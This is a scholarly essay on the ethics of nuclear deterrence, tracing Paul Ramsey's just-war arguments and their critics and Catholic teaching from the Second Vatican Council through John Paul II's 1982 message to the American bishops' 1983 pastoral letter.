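Walzer replies that the bomb is different from other weapons with two uses, such as a rifle, because it was made to kill whole populations and deters only because it can. Nobody thinks the worse of a rifle's owner because he could turn it on the innocent. Walzer says people are responsible for the threats they live by, even if they never say them aloud. His comparison works best against a government that relies on its enemy's fear but thinks itself blameless because it never states the threat. It is less clear that a government is threatening cities if it has honestly renounced attacks on them and arranged its forces accordingly, but its enemy doesn't believe it. We do not usually hold a truthful person responsible for a threat because someone else thinks he is lying.

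In the 1960s, Ramsey allowed a bluff as a last resort. If an especially reckless enemy remained undeterred, the state could cultivate the appearance of being committed to attacking cities, so long as it had no such commitment. It would be trying to deceive the enemy by hinting at an attack it did not intend, unlike a government whose honest promises are not believed. Walzer remarks that Ramsey, who is usually willing to explain himself, is vague about what cultivating this appearance would involve.

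### Giving up the bluff

A state could hardly keep up this appearance with words alone. It would need target lists, orders and exercises, which brings back the objection that a bluffing leader still needs subordinates who would fire.

In 1965 Stein considered whether the leader could escape this difficulty by telling the crews the secret. He thought not, because everyone who operated the weapons would have to keep it, and any softness would gradually show in crises. Citizens would be implicated as well, because they could support the policy only as it appeared to them, which was as a policy of destroying cities.

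Ramsey later stopped defending the bluff. The text usually cited for his change of mind is a 1973 essay, *A Political Ethics Context for Strategic Thinking*. He came to believe that the bluff would fail because an enemy would find out what the leaders really intended. He also objected that, even if the leaders' own intentions were innocent, they would be relying on thousands of men in silos, aircraft and submarines who were prepared to commit murder in some circumstances, and that it is wrong to draw another person into grave sin.

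Only the second reason is strictly moral, and it would hold even if the secret were perfectly safe. It explains how a leader can be at fault without intending murder himself, because he has led others to intend it and needs them to keep that intention. On Anscombe's view, obedience does not excuse a soldier who intends to fire on a city because his president seems to want it. A president who knows he will never give the order has still led the soldier to intend murder.

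The rest of Ramsey's deterrent is sounder without the bluff. A government can then sincerely announce that it will never attack cities. It can train its crews for military targets only, so that nobody in the force has to intend anything the government would be ashamed to state in public. The enemy may still doubt that the government will keep to this policy, and that doubt may still deter him.

But Ramsey's moral reason for abandoning the bluff also counts against threatening disproportionate attacks. The crew assigned to attack the missile base beside the town must be willing to kill two million people to destroy it. Their target is military, but if the attack would be wrong, the government is again asking them to be ready to do wrong. Ramsey could reply that they are ready to obey only orders that have passed the test of proportionality. The government would then have to give up its threat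 against the base, because an honest government could not expect the order to pass.

The size of the arsenal matters too. Stein cites an estimate that the United States could destroy the larger Soviet cities seventy-eight times over with one-megaton bombs, even if half the carriers failed to arrive. A government with that many warheads may not intend to burn cities, since its enemy may have a great many silos and airfields. But if it kept far more warheads than its military targets could explain, it would weaken its own assurances. If it kept the excess in order to weaken them, it would be bluffing again, this time through the weapons it kept.

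### Deaths that the strategy needs

Walzer has a more fundamental objection, which does not depend on the bluff. Ramsey calls the civilian deaths collateral, or incidental to the attack, yet part of his strategy relies on them. If nuclear strikes on military forces killed few civilians, the prospect of those deaths could not deter anyone. Walzer thinks that anyone who designs a policy around an effect must take responsibility for it, and that the word "collateral" then loses much of its meaning. He compares Ramsey's many distinctions to the epicycles that Ptolemaic astronomers added to save their theory, and says that Ramsey comes close to what Anscombe called double-think about double effect.

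Ramsey had answered a related criticism in the 1960s from the political scientist Robert Tucker, who argued that an attacker who knows his raid will kill large numbers of civilians cannot say that their deaths are unintended, and that such deaths serve as a means to destroying the target. As the Political Theology Network's *The Nuclear Revolution and the Bellum Contra Bellum Justum* reports the exchange, Ramsey replied that Tucker had inferred the intention from the devastation, when he should have asked what the attackers planned to destroy and how. On Ramsey's view, even an attack that levelled a city could be discriminate if it was directed at a legitimate target there and the civilian deaths were incidental. It might still be forbidden, because the deaths could be out of proportion to what the attack would achieve.

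This is a good answer to Tucker. The civilian deaths would contribute nothing during the attack itself, much as the bomber in Dumitrescu's example does not use the civilians beside the munitions factory. But the answer does not address Walzer's objection, which concerns the years before any attack. In peacetime, the prospect of those deaths helps to deter the enemy, as Ramsey intends.

The best defence of Ramsey here is that deterrence relies on the prospect of deaths, not on the deaths themselves. A state that deters war by pointing out how many people would die has killed nobody, and if war comes anyway, the deaths will be of no use to it. The danger to civilians is a side effect of a plan of attack that the state is entitled to make, not a means of frightening the enemy.

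A shopkeeper may keep a gun to defend himself against armed robbers. Suppose one robber always brings his small son in the car, and stays away from this shop for fear that a stray bullet might hit the boy. The shopkeeper does nothing wrong by being glad of this, or even by reminding the robber of the risk. He did not put the child in the car, and Ramsey's state, unlike whoever arranged the traffic scheme, has not tied anyone to a bumper.

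Now suppose that the shopkeeper replaces his rifle with a shotgun because its wider spread would put the boy in more danger. He is then using the child, as he would be if he objected to the robber leaving the boy with a grandmother. The example suggests that a state treats civilian deaths as a side effect only if it is willing to reduce them when it can, even though this will make its threat less frightening. It must accept smaller and more accurate warheads that would serve the same military purpose, and it must not object if the enemy moves his missile bases away from towns. Dworkin's objection to threats against cities, that they work only while civilians remain in danger, applies to any state that fails this test.

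A state that passed the test would answer Walzer's objection, but part of its deterrent would shrink as its weapons improved. According to the essay in *Providence*, Ramsey's reasoning about counterforce bears on whether the United States should replace its older warheads with lower-yield ones, now that its missiles are more accurate. The demand to reduce civilian deaths favours the change, provided leaders would not be more willing to use the new weapons.

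Walzer unintentionally helps Ramsey argue that the remaining deterrent would be enough. He thinks that once both great powers had large numbers of nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, almost any imaginable strategy would deter a major war between them. If so, a state might as well adopt the most moral strategy available. But Walzer thinks this because both sides can see "the stark reality of ultimate horror" behind every strategy, and that horror includes the destruction of cities. Ramsey's government can disown any intention to cause that destruction, but it cannot honestly deny that its safety depends partly on the enemy's fear of it.

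### How many deaths, and would the war stop there?

The side-effect argument would be of little practical use if nearly every attack it allowed were disproportionate. Anthony Kenny, who had reviewed Stein's collection in 1961, took up this problem in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). He does not discuss Ramsey in this part of the book, but he sets out a case close to Ramsey's and calls it the most powerful ethical defence of the deterrent. On this argument, a limited nuclear attack on an aggressor's armies, transport, economy and command might stop him while leaving most of his people alive. Many civilians would die, but perhaps fewer than would suffer if he won, and fewer than the Allies had thought tolerable in the war against Hitler.

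Kenny doubts the arithmetic. A British government exercise in 1981 simulated a Soviet attack that hit only five targets around the edge of London, such as Heathrow, and none in inner London. It estimated that five million people in the London area would die within two months. Much of eastern Europe is less crowded, but Kenny still expects strikes on military and economic targets there to kill tens of millions. He finds the comparison with Hitler's war grotesque, because Hitler's own armies, police and jailers caused most of the deaths in it. In his view, the Allies' good reasons for fighting Hitler do not justify killing as many people as Hitler did.

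Strikes on tanks in a desert or submarines at sea would kill far fewer civilians, and Kenny accepts that some such strikes could be legitimate in themselves. But he points out that defenders of deterrence do not claim that threatening them would be enough to deter an enemy. Ramsey could reply that it might be, if the enemy also remained unsure what would follow, though his defence would then depend heavily on that uncertainty.

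Walzer also argues that if a bomb aimed at a military target destroys a city as a side effect, the other side will feel obliged to aim at a city in return. A government could avoid this by using only very small warheads, but he thinks these would be little better than conventional explosives, so there would be no reason to use them. This dilemma is too simple, since a weapon's effects also depend on where it explodes, but his fear of escalation is harder to dismiss. He adds that nobody sane would begin such a war without being prepared to carry it through to the end.

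Defenders of limited strikes reply that an aggressor would want to save his own cities and would therefore spare Western ones. Kenny asks why the aggressor would think that holding back would save them. If he spares London because he fears that the West would otherwise destroy Moscow, then the war stays limited only because of a threat that the defenders of limited strikes have called immoral. Stein had made the same objection to counterforce strategies in 1965. McMahan makes the related point that the threat of a larger war makes a small nuclear strike frightening. In Kenny's example, that threat is also supposed to keep the strike small.

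Ramsey could answer that the aggressor would have other reasons to stop. The aggressor might want to keep some of his army, or he might not believe his enemy's promise to spare his cities. Both are possible, but a government that justifies keeping nuclear weapons by the option of a limited strike is risking its own cities on these reasons, and the risk is greater if the aggressor believes its promise. Kenny also points out that the just-war tradition requires some hope of success. A leader judging whether a strike is proportionate must count the retaliation it may provoke as well as the deaths at the target.

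Proportionality was supposed to limit what Ramsey's reading of discrimination allowed. He left its application to the "political prudence" of statesmen, and Tucker complained that the idea gave them almost no concrete guidance. A statesman who applies proportionality strictly may find that few of the attacks he has threatened are ever permissible. If he then honestly declares that he will strike only when the deaths are proportionate, the enemy can work out that he will hardly ever strike.

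### Two demands on the statesman

Some critics trace these difficulties to a second concern in Ramsey's ethics, the preservation of political order. He bases the absolute immunity of civilians on love of neighbour. But he also thinks that God keeps a fallen world from chaos through governments and their use of force, and that leaders must not let it slide into disorder. In his 1966 article he writes that "any order is better than none at all", and he calls deterrent systems costly and dangerous but not necessarily immoral.

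Ramsey's concern for order shows in how he proceeds when a threat he can justify seems too weak to prevent war, though he does not say that order may override the rule against murder. Stein would conclude that the state must give up the deterrent. Ramsey instead looks for something more that an enemy might fear: first civilian deaths beside military targets, then the double use of the weapons, and then, for a time, a bluff. He argues for each step, but seems never to seriously consider that the search might fail. He let a moral objection take something away from the deterrent only once, when he dropped the bluff.

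Ramsey had a practical reason for wanting to justify as much of deterrence as he honestly could. He feared that people who thought everything about deterrence was wicked, but saw no way to do without it, would "set no limit" on what they did. This fear is plausible, since a general who believes he is already damned for threatening cities may not care much whether his missiles are aimed at a factory or a school. Anscombe had said much the same about the effects of pacifism. Walzer agrees with the warning about conventional war but draws the opposite lesson about nuclear deterrence, where he thinks that drawing moral lines that make no real difference discredits the rules of war in the cases where they do matter. He would rather admit that the threats are immoral and defend them, for the present, as a necessity.

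Ramsey continued to resist that conclusion, and he was still defending just-war reasoning against the Methodist bishops at the end of his life. He had hoped for support from Rome, and he was delighted in 1965 when the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of cities, because it had put discrimination at the centre of its teaching on war. But he thought the Council might also have made clear that deterrence should rest on the threat of "not indiscriminate acts of war".

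## From the Second Vatican Council to John Paul II's message, 1965 to 1982

The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in Rome from 1962 to 1965, set out its teaching on war in *Gaudium et spes*, a document on the Church in the modern world. The bishops condemned the destruction of cities but did not decide whether a state may threaten it. Over the next seventeen years, the American bishops and then Pope John Paul II tried to work out what this teaching meant for governments that already had nuclear weapons.

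### The condemnation of 1965

In section 80 of the English text from the Holy See (1965), the bishops call any act of war "aimed indiscriminately at the destruction of entire cities", or of large areas with their people, "a crime against God and man himself". As Ramsey pointed out in 1966, Pius XII and John XXIII had mostly asked instead whether a war was defensive and whether its destruction was out of proportion. Under those tests, a country under attack could still have argued that bombing cities was a proportionate defence. The Council ruled out that argument, because its rule also binds the defending side.

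The bishops wrote of "scientific weapons", not nuclear ones. Ramsey thought they might have chosen the phrase because conventional bombs had destroyed cities before Hiroshima. Section 80 does not cover a nuclear attack on a fleet at sea, although some reports from Rome claimed that the Council had condemned every use of nuclear weapons. The section also leaves open the case on which Ramsey and Anscombe disagreed, an attack that levels a city to destroy a military target inside it.

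In section 79 the bishops wrote that actions that deliberately violate natural law are crimes, that orders to commit them are also crimes, and that "blind obedience cannot excuse those who yield to them". Their worst example was the extermination of a people, and they gave their highest praise to those who openly resist such orders. They also praised soldiers who serve properly, calling them "agents of security and freedom". This teaching requires a missile officer to refuse an order to fire on a city, but the bishops did not say whether he may take the post in the first place.

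### "Peace of a sort"

Section 81 deals with deterrence, mostly by describing it. The bishops wrote that states do not amass these weapons only to use them, since people think a nation's defence depends on its ability to retaliate at once, and that many regard this as the most effective way to keep "peace of a sort". They did not say whether this view was right. They wrote "Whatever be the facts about this method of deterrence" and turned to the arms race, which they called a treacherous trap that injures the poor. They wanted governments to disarm together, "not unilaterally", by agreement and with safeguards. Nebel and Giudetti, in *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church Regarding Nuclear Deterrence*, conclude that the Council stated the paradox of deterrence and chose not to discuss it.

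The Council's bishops had fought over deterrence. Winters (1982), in *Nuclear Deterrence Morality*, recounts that many French bishops wanted to condemn both deterrence and the arsenals behind it. The archbishop of Paris feared that nobody could control such weapons, and the bishop of Verdun called for complete disarmament. An early draft had described deterrence as perhaps "the last road to peace now remaining in the world", but opponents had that paragraph removed. A group of eleven prelates around Philip Hannan, the archbishop of New Orleans, then tried and failed to have the Council say plainly that deterrence makes war less likely.

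Ramsey read the result as permission. He argued that Catholic teaching distinguishes what is permitted from what would be better, and that nothing in the text makes deterrence impermissible. But by his own account, the bishops who removed the paragraph thought that if the Council could not condemn the possession of nuclear weapons, it should at least not approve it. The silence they fought for can hardly count as approval, though it does not count as condemnation either.

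### From use to threat

The American bishops began by repeating the Council's condemnation of weapons used to destroy whole cities, in a 1968 pastoral letter, *Human Life in Our Day*. The theologian J. Brian Benestad traces their statements in *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, published in Crisis Magazine.

Peter Gerety, the archbishop of Newark, went further in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January 1976. He repeated that using these weapons was forbidden, but said that possessing them for deterrence might "possibly be legitimated as the lesser of two evils". He thought even this was questionable unless the government treated deterrence as "an interim expedient" and made extraordinary efforts to negotiate reductions. Gerety also criticised the United States for being prepared to use nuclear weapons against cities. Benestad infers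 that he would have allowed a deterrent aimed at cities if the government never meant to fire it, and complains that Gerety said nothing about the constant deception such a bluff would require.

In November 1976 the bishops seemed to rule this out. Their letter on the moral life, *To Live in Christ Jesus*, said that it is wrong to attack civilian populations or "to threaten to attack them" as part of a strategy of deterrence. This rule is stricter than the wrongful intentions principle, which does not rule out a bluff. Ramsey had given one reason for it in 1973, when he objected that bluffing leaders rely on crews who would fire.

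The bishops did not say that possessing the weapons was wrong. Benestad asks whether a government that possesses them has already declared an intention to use them. The answer depends on what else the government does. If it lists cities as targets and trains crews to attack them, it is making the threat even if no official states it. If it stores the warheads while negotiating their destruction, the case is much less clear.

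### Krol's toleration

Cardinal John Krol, the archbishop of Philadelphia, testified before the same committee in September 1979 as it considered SALT II, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. He presented a position that the governing board of the bishops' conference had agreed. He condemned the use of strategic nuclear weapons and also the "declared intent" to use them that American policy involved. But he was willing to tolerate possession of the weapons as the lesser of two evils, provided that negotiations were moving towards "the phasing out altogether of nuclear deterrence".

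According to Winters, most American bishops agreed with Krol that the country need not dismantle its arsenal at once. They thought the weapons steadied relations between the two powers, even without any threat to use them, and that suddenly giving them up would be worse than keeping them until both sides could make cuts together.

This argument works only if the government is moving away from deterrence. Barrie Paskins's adulterer could say that he was staying with a suicidal woman only until he could leave her safely, but if he had no plan to leave, he would just be having an affair. Krol likewise said that if the hope of negotiated disarmament disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to move to "uncompromising condemnation of both use and possession" of nuclear weapons.

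Krol's toleration could therefore expire, but he set no deadline and named no event that would oblige bishops to withdraw it. Honest observers could disagree about whether hope remained. The Senate never voted on SALT II, and disappointment with negotiations could have turned many bishops against possession. But by 1982, Winters reports, a large majority of the American bishops still tentatively held Krol's position, while a smaller group wanted to go further. Raymond Hunthausen, the archbishop of Seattle, was refusing to pay half of his federal income tax in protest, and Leroy Matthiesen, the bishop of Amarillo, had urged Catholics at a local nuclear weapons plant to consider resigning.

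It is also unclear how much Krol tolerated. He said that American deterrence involved a declared intention that was wrong. He therefore tolerated the missiles but not the policy they served. A government that followed him would have had to withdraw its threat immediately while keeping the missiles for the time being.

In *The American Hierarchy and Nuclear Weapons* (1982), the Jesuit Langan thought this kind of position was incoherent. He wrote that a settled intention never to use nuclear weapons would make them "literally useless as well as irrational and needlessly provocative". Yet he also wrote that a government facing nuclear weapons would be extremely foolish to assume that its adversary will not use them immorally, whatever the adversary declares. If that is right, the weapons would still deter even if their owner honestly promised not to fire them.

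Langan argues more convincingly that a legitimate deterrent needs some morally permissible use, such as attacks on concentrations of tanks or on missile silos. Commanders could honestly prepare to use a force against such targets, whereas Krol's force seems to have no role beyond existing. Langan grants that his examples are abstract and that any use of a nuclear weapon would greatly increase the danger of a catastrophic exchange.

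### The sentence of June 1982

In June 1982 the United Nations General Assembly held its second special session on disarmament. John Paul II sent a message dated 7 June, and his secretary of state, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, read it aloud in French on 11 June. Crisis Magazine (1982) reported that the press gallery was almost empty and that the major American newspapers carried nothing about it.

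Catholics would argue for years about a sentence in section 8 of *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*. John Paul II (1982) wrote there that in current conditions "deterrence" based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable" as "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament", but certainly not as an end in itself.

Several English versions soon circulated. A United Nations summary had "might still be judged", and a Catholic news service printed "dissuasion based on equilibrium". The Vatican's own English and French texts do not match exactly either. World military spending is $100 per person in the English text and $110 in the French, John Paul II (1982), *Message du Pape Jean-Paul II à la IIème session extraordinaire*. It would be unwise to base a doctrine on a single word in either version, but where they differ the French should carry more weight,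 because Casaroli read out the French text.

John Paul II never lists the "current conditions" (*les conditions actuelles*). Elsewhere in the message he describes distrust between two armed camps and regrets the lack of a world authority able to keep the peace. His acceptance could lapse if these conditions improved, because states would then need deterrence less, or if they got worse, because a deterrent that had become part of an accelerating arms race would no longer be leading to disarmament.

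The English text puts "deterrence" in quotation marks, which makes the pope seem to distance himself from the word. In the French he wrote *une dissuasion*, "a deterrence", without quotation marks. The indefinite article suggests that he was judging a kind of deterrence that fits the description he goes on to give, and not necessarily the policies governments were following in 1982.

That description starts with "balance" (*l'équilibre*). In section 3, John Paul II agrees with those who had called the balance of forces a "balance of terror", and he quotes Paul VI's warning that each side will seek a margin of superiority for fear of falling behind. He adds that this tendency seems to be prevailing, perhaps more strongly than before. A government therefore could not assume that its own deterrent was based on balance. But balance depends on how the two forces compare, not on where they are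 aimed. Two states with equal numbers of missiles pointed at each other's cities would be in balance, even though the Council had condemned the attack that each was preparing.

Deterrence must also be a "step" towards disarmament. The French word, *étape*, can also mean a stage of a journey, and some English versions have "stage". The difference matters a little, because a step must help to bring disarmament about, perhaps by giving each side enough security to negotiate, whereas a stage may require only that the government intends to leave deterrence behind. Nebel and Giudetti take the stricter view. They conclude from the message as a whole that nuclear powers must stop seeking clear superiority and must commit themselves to concrete disarmament measures. This is a fair summary of what John Paul II wanted, but he did not say that breaking either condition would end his acceptance of deterrence.

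John Paul II wrote that deterrence "may still be judged" acceptable (*peut encore être jugée*), not that it is acceptable, and he did not say who should judge it. "Still" implies that the judgement could change. Krol deferentially suggested that "tolerable" would be more precise than "acceptable", a word the French text also uses. He defined toleration as passively living with something unsatisfactory for the sake of a greater good. "Tolerable" makes clear that deterrence is not good in itself, but Krol's definition describes the Church's position better than that of a government, which is not passive when it builds, maintains and replaces nuclear missiles.

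In the next sentence, John Paul II warned that to ensure peace it was indispensable not to be satisfied with "this minimum". In the English text, he calls the minimum "susceptible to the real danger of explosion". The French is stronger, describing it as *toujours grevé d'un réel danger d'explosion* (always burdened with a real danger of explosion). This implies that the danger is part of deterrence even while deterrence is working. Like the Council, John Paul II conceded that deterrence might provide a peace of sorts but told governments not to settle for it.

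### What the pope did not decide

In November 1980 the bishops of England and Wales had published a list of questions they could not yet answer. They asked whether a state may ever use a weapon of mass destruction, whether it may threaten or intend such an attack, and whether it may own the weapon to prevent war. John Paul II's sentence bears only on the last question, possession.

He did not say whether any nuclear attack could be right. In section 5 of the French text, he asks for greater precautions against possible errors in the use of nuclear weapons. He probably meant accidents and false alarms, though the phrase could be read as a hint that there is also a correct use. The English text has only "possible misuse".

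The message also does not settle whether a state may intend to use its arsenal or merely threaten to. Winters (1984) notes this in *After Tension, Detente* and thinks it was probably not an oversight. He adds that the pope may not even have meant nuclear deterrence, since conventional forces could also deter. Strictly speaking this is true, but few people hearing about a "balance of terror" at the United Nations in 1982 would have thought of conventional forces.

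Readers filled these gaps differently. Crisis Magazine read the message as reaffirming that nuclear weapons are horrible but in certain cases necessary as deterrents, although John Paul II had called deterrence acceptable, not necessary. The American bishops were citing the message in a draft letter that called deterrence wrong but tolerable. Benestad pointed out that the pope had nowhere said that deterrence was wrong, and he thought the bishops should admit that they disagreed with the pope. The disagreement may be smaller than Benestad thought, because the bishops were condemning threats against civilians, which the pope had not discussed.

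In Europe, Cardinal Basil Hume of Westminster cited the message in 1982 and seemed to add that a temporary right to have the deterrent included a right to threaten its use. Winters heard that Hume meant only the threat implicit in possession. In May 1983 the Dutch bishops condemned all use of nuclear weapons and allowed governments to keep them for the time being, but did not approve of threats to use them. That November the French bishops accepted that their country's strategy targeted cities and that the Council had condemned any such attack. They nevertheless wrote that "threat is not use" and defended the threat as the lesser evil.

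That distinction does little to help the people who would carry out the threat. A few years earlier Jacques Jullien, a French bishop, had written about a promising young submarine officer from his former parish in Brest. The officer resigned because he could not reconcile his oath to carry out the deterrent threat with his moral and religious convictions. Jullien still defended the French nuclear force.

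Casaroli himself was more definite in San Francisco in November 1983. He said the consequences of a nuclear war "exclude even the hypothesis of recourse to" nuclear weapons, even precise and limited ones. He found general agreement that states might still produce and stockpile them "not in order to be used", but to prevent the other side from using its own. This goes further than the 1982 message. If he was right, there is no morally permissible use of the kind that Langan thought a legitimate deterrent needed. His account still leaves open what a government should tell its enemy or its own crews.

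It was also unsettled who would decide that deterrence was no longer acceptable. R. P. Bär, an auxiliary bishop in Rotterdam, had argued early in 1982 that national bishops' conferences should not take positions that Rome had not taken. Yet much of the judgement depends on facts that governments keep secret. The Scottish bishops, who had condemned both the use and the threat of nuclear weapons that March, complained that citizens did not know what retaliation was planned in their name. In December a delegation from the bishops of England and Wales asked the British foreign secretary, Francis Pym, whether any effective nuclear threat could be carried out without breaking the rules of discrimination or proportionality, and how likely a limited nuclear strike was to escalate. According to Winters, the government had published no reply by 1984.

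## The American bishops' strictly conditioned acceptance, 1983

In May 1983 the American bishops gave their own answers to several questions that John Paul II had left open the year before. Their pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), comes close to condemning every use of nuclear weapons but accepts nuclear deterrence on strict conditions. Critics have mostly asked whether these two positions are consistent.

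### Three drafts and two consultations

Winters reports that a committee under Joseph Bernardin, then archbishop of Cincinnati, had been working on the letter since November 1980. It heard evidence from former defence secretaries, arms-control specialists and theologians, including Ramsey. The Carnegie Council's *From Nuclear Deterrence to Disarmament* describes the committee's chief staff member, the priest J. Bryan Hehir, as the letter's principal architect.

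The committee presented a first draft in June 1982, a second in November and a third the following spring. At one stage the bishops called deterrence wrong but tolerable, much as Krol had in 1979. In the final text they moved closer to the pope's message and gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance".

On 15 January 1983 William Clark, President Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to Bernardin to explain American targeting policy. On 18 and 19 January the drafters met representatives of the European bishops' conferences at the Vatican. The Europeans had a stake in the American pastoral letter because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, and because several of their conferences were preparing letters of their own.

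The bishops adopted the final text in Chicago on 3 May by 238 votes to 9. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* points out that Raymond Hunthausen, Leroy Matthiesen and other opponents of the deterrent voted in favour, although the bishops say in the letter that they do not advocate unilateral disarmament.

### Cities, first use and limited war

The bishops begin their discussion of nuclear strategy with attacks on cities because they want civilian immunity to be their "first word" on the subject. They say that no circumstances could justify using nuclear weapons to destroy a population centre. This applies even to retaliation for the destruction of American cities, since the people who would die had no part in their government's decision. Anscombe had said the same about enemies who break the rules, but the bishops were addressing citizens of a country whose safety seemed to depend on rejecting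 that view.

They also reject any first use of nuclear weapons, "on however restricted a scale", because of the risk of escalation. A nuclear shell fired at a column of tanks might kill only soldiers, so the principle of discrimination alone would not forbid it. But the bishops had heard from experts who doubted that the firing would stop there. They cite Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, who thought the odds were high that both sides would lose control, and a retired general, A. S. Collins, who said commanders would have too little information and too little time. The bishops conclude that no government may take the risk of starting such a war. Their conclusion depends on these estimates, which some defenders of deterrence disputed.

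The ban on first use was awkward in Europe, where NATO relied on the nuclear threat to make up for weaker conventional forces. The bishops urged NATO to move quickly towards a no-first-use pledge, but allowed it time to build up other defences and reluctantly accepted that this might cost more. In the meantime, they said, an invader would still have to fear that a large conventional war could become nuclear through accident or miscalculation. They were therefore relying, at least for a while, on the enemy's fear of an event that they thought no government could rightly bring about. Ramsey had relied on a similar fear when he wrote of the fog of war.

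The bishops are less definite about a limited nuclear reply to a nuclear attack. They do not forbid it outright, but they ask whether leaders would know what was happening and could make precise decisions under pressure, whether commanders could keep to discriminate targets, and whether computers would work without error. They also ask whether even a "limited" war would kill millions of people, and what radiation and famine would do afterwards. Until someone answers these questions satisfactorily, they remain "highly skeptical", and they put the burden of proof on those who believe such a war could stay limited.

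### Sixty targets in Moscow

The bishops ask whether a nation may threaten what it may never do, but do not answer directly. They say it is wrong to *intend* to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence. In 1976 they had condemned even the threat to attack civilians. The 1983 wording is narrower and would technically allow a bluff, though they do not recommend one. Because this wording condemns an intention, the bishops also had to find out what the American government intended.

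The bishops knew that public statements might not settle the matter. Strategists distinguish declaratory policy, which is what a government says it would do, from action policy, which is how it plans to use its weapons. The United States had announced several strategies since the 1950s, but the bishops note that its action policy had changed much less.

Clark's letter was the most helpful official statement they received. He repeated the official assurance that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such", and said that those two words were not deliberately opaque. He added that it would be irresponsible to suggest that anything inside a city was safe, because the Soviets might then move their forces there.

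Clark's worry was reasonable. Under the principle of discrimination, an army does not make a missile battery immune from attack by putting it next to a school. But he was promising the people of Moscow much less than he seemed to be, because the United States might well aim at things around them without aiming at the people themselves.

The bishops had learned that the American war plan identified 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone and 40,000 across the Soviet Union. The quotation marks around "military" are theirs. The list does not show how many of these targets the United States would strike, or in what order. But even a fraction of 60 nuclear explosions would destroy most of Moscow, though every officer involved could truthfully say that he had not aimed at the city.

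Reagan administration officials did not deny this. They told the bishops that they hoped to keep any nuclear exchange limited but were prepared to retaliate massively if necessary. They also agreed that a substantial exchange confined to military targets might kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities.

The bishops therefore accept that Clark's assurance meets the requirement of discrimination, at least in principle, and turn to proportionality. They say that considering only whether an attack is aimed at civilians ignores some of its worst consequences. They write that it would be perverse to justify a weapon that "unintentionally" killed a million innocent people because they happened to live near a military target. More accurate missiles would not solve the problem, because many small, discriminate strikes could together still kill an enormous number of people.

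The bishops say in their summary that no deterrence strategy may include an *intention* to use nuclear weapons in a way that would violate either discrimination or proportionality. So a government may not plan to destroy a missile base if the deaths in the next town would outweigh the value of destroying it, however much the plan frightens the enemy. The bishops therefore disagree with Ramsey, who thought it was sometimes permissible for a state to threaten a disproportionate attack.

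Proportionality gives less definite answers than discrimination does. *Whither Nuclear Deterrence*, a 1986 survey of the moral literature, describes a debate in which Sydney Bailey, the chairman of a British Christian council on disarmament, asked how anyone could weigh several million dead civilians against a Soviet occupation of Australia or Iran. The bishops admit that people will judge such cases differently, but they think some attacks are so destructive that they are undoubtedly disproportionate. That is surely right about the destruction of Moscow, but it is less helpful to a planner who has to decide whether to attack an airfield outside a town of thirty thousand people.

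### What the conditions rule out

Hehir later explained that the bishops had placed two kinds of restraint on deterrence. They allowed it only for a time, while governments moved towards another basis for their security, and they limited what it could be for. In the letter these restraints become three criteria:

1. Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. A government may not plan for a long war of repeated nuclear strikes, or for "prevailing" in one.
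2. A government needs only enough weapons to deter, and must not seek superiority.
3. Deterrence must be a step towards progressive disarmament. Before adding a weapon or changing its strategy, a government must ask whether this would make further steps more or less likely.

The limit on purpose is looser than it looks. Just before listing the criteria, the bishops say that deterrence may also prevent "other actions which could lead directly to a nuclear exchange". A defender of NATO could argue that a Soviet invasion of West Germany would have been such an action.

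Using these criteria, the bishops oppose adding missiles that can quickly destroy hardened silos but are vulnerable to attack. In a crisis, the owner of such a missile would have to fire it early or risk losing it, and his enemy, knowing this, might fire first. The bishops say in a note that several experts put two new American missiles, the MX and the Pershing II, in this class. They also oppose plans for fighting nuclear war that go beyond what deterrence requires, and proposals that blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

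The bishops want the superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons, under agreements each side can verify, and then to cut their arsenals deeply. They want all countries to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, and any others that an advancing army might overrun, because commanders might feel forced to use them quickly. They also ask for stronger controls against unauthorised or accidental launch, and warn that advanced command systems must not become "hair triggers" that launch automatically on warning of an attack.

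The bishops do not say what a morally acceptable deterrent should target. Aiming missiles at cities violates the principle of discrimination, and aiming them at military targets inside cities would usually violate proportionality. Missiles aimed at remote silos would kill fewer people, but the bishops worry that they would give the enemy a reason to fire before losing his own missiles. A force that threatened only the enemy's weapons might therefore make war more likely in a crisis. The bishops could argue that a small retaliatory force aimed at army bases in unpopulated areas avoids all three objections, but they do not, and such a force might not have deterred the Soviet Union.

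They are more specific about how disarmament might begin. Each side could take limited steps on its own, for a fixed period, and see whether the other responded. If the other side did not, the United States would no longer be bound. Their example is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop nuclear testing and the Soviet leader Khrushchev proposed a limited test ban a month later. This is a sensible way to deal with an adversary one does not trust, but it leaves open whether deterrence would still be morally acceptable if every such step failed. The bishops set no deadline, and they drop Krol's warning that the Church might one day have to condemn the possession of nuclear weapons.

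The political scientist Robert Tucker, who had argued with Ramsey in the 1960s, objected that the justification of deterrence should not depend on disarmament. He admired much of the letter but thought a world without nuclear weapons was close to utopian. He believed a government should make deterrence as effective as it can, try to limit the destruction if deterrence fails, and admit that these aims may conflict. His position is candid about the choices governments face, but it makes permanent an acceptance that the bishops gave only because they thought it temporary. The bishops' condition soon caused trouble within their conference, and by November 1985 six bishops were arguing that the government was not meeting it.

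### What a Catholic must believe

The bishops say repeatedly that not everything in the letter carries the same authority. They restate moral principles that bind everyone, such as the immunity of civilians and the requirement of proportionality, and they repeat what popes and the Council had taught. When they apply these principles to particular weapons and policies, however, they are making prudential judgements, which depend on facts, and people of good will may differ on them. Such judgements are "not binding in conscience", though Catholics should take them seriously. The bishops give their treatment of the first use of nuclear weapons as an example of such a judgement.

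So a Catholic general who had considered the bishops' objections could still argue that NATO should keep the option of using nuclear weapons first, but not that it should destroy Leningrad to save Hamburg. He would have to show that the use he proposed was discriminate and proportionate, and the dispute would then mostly be about what the weapons would do and how the Soviets would react.

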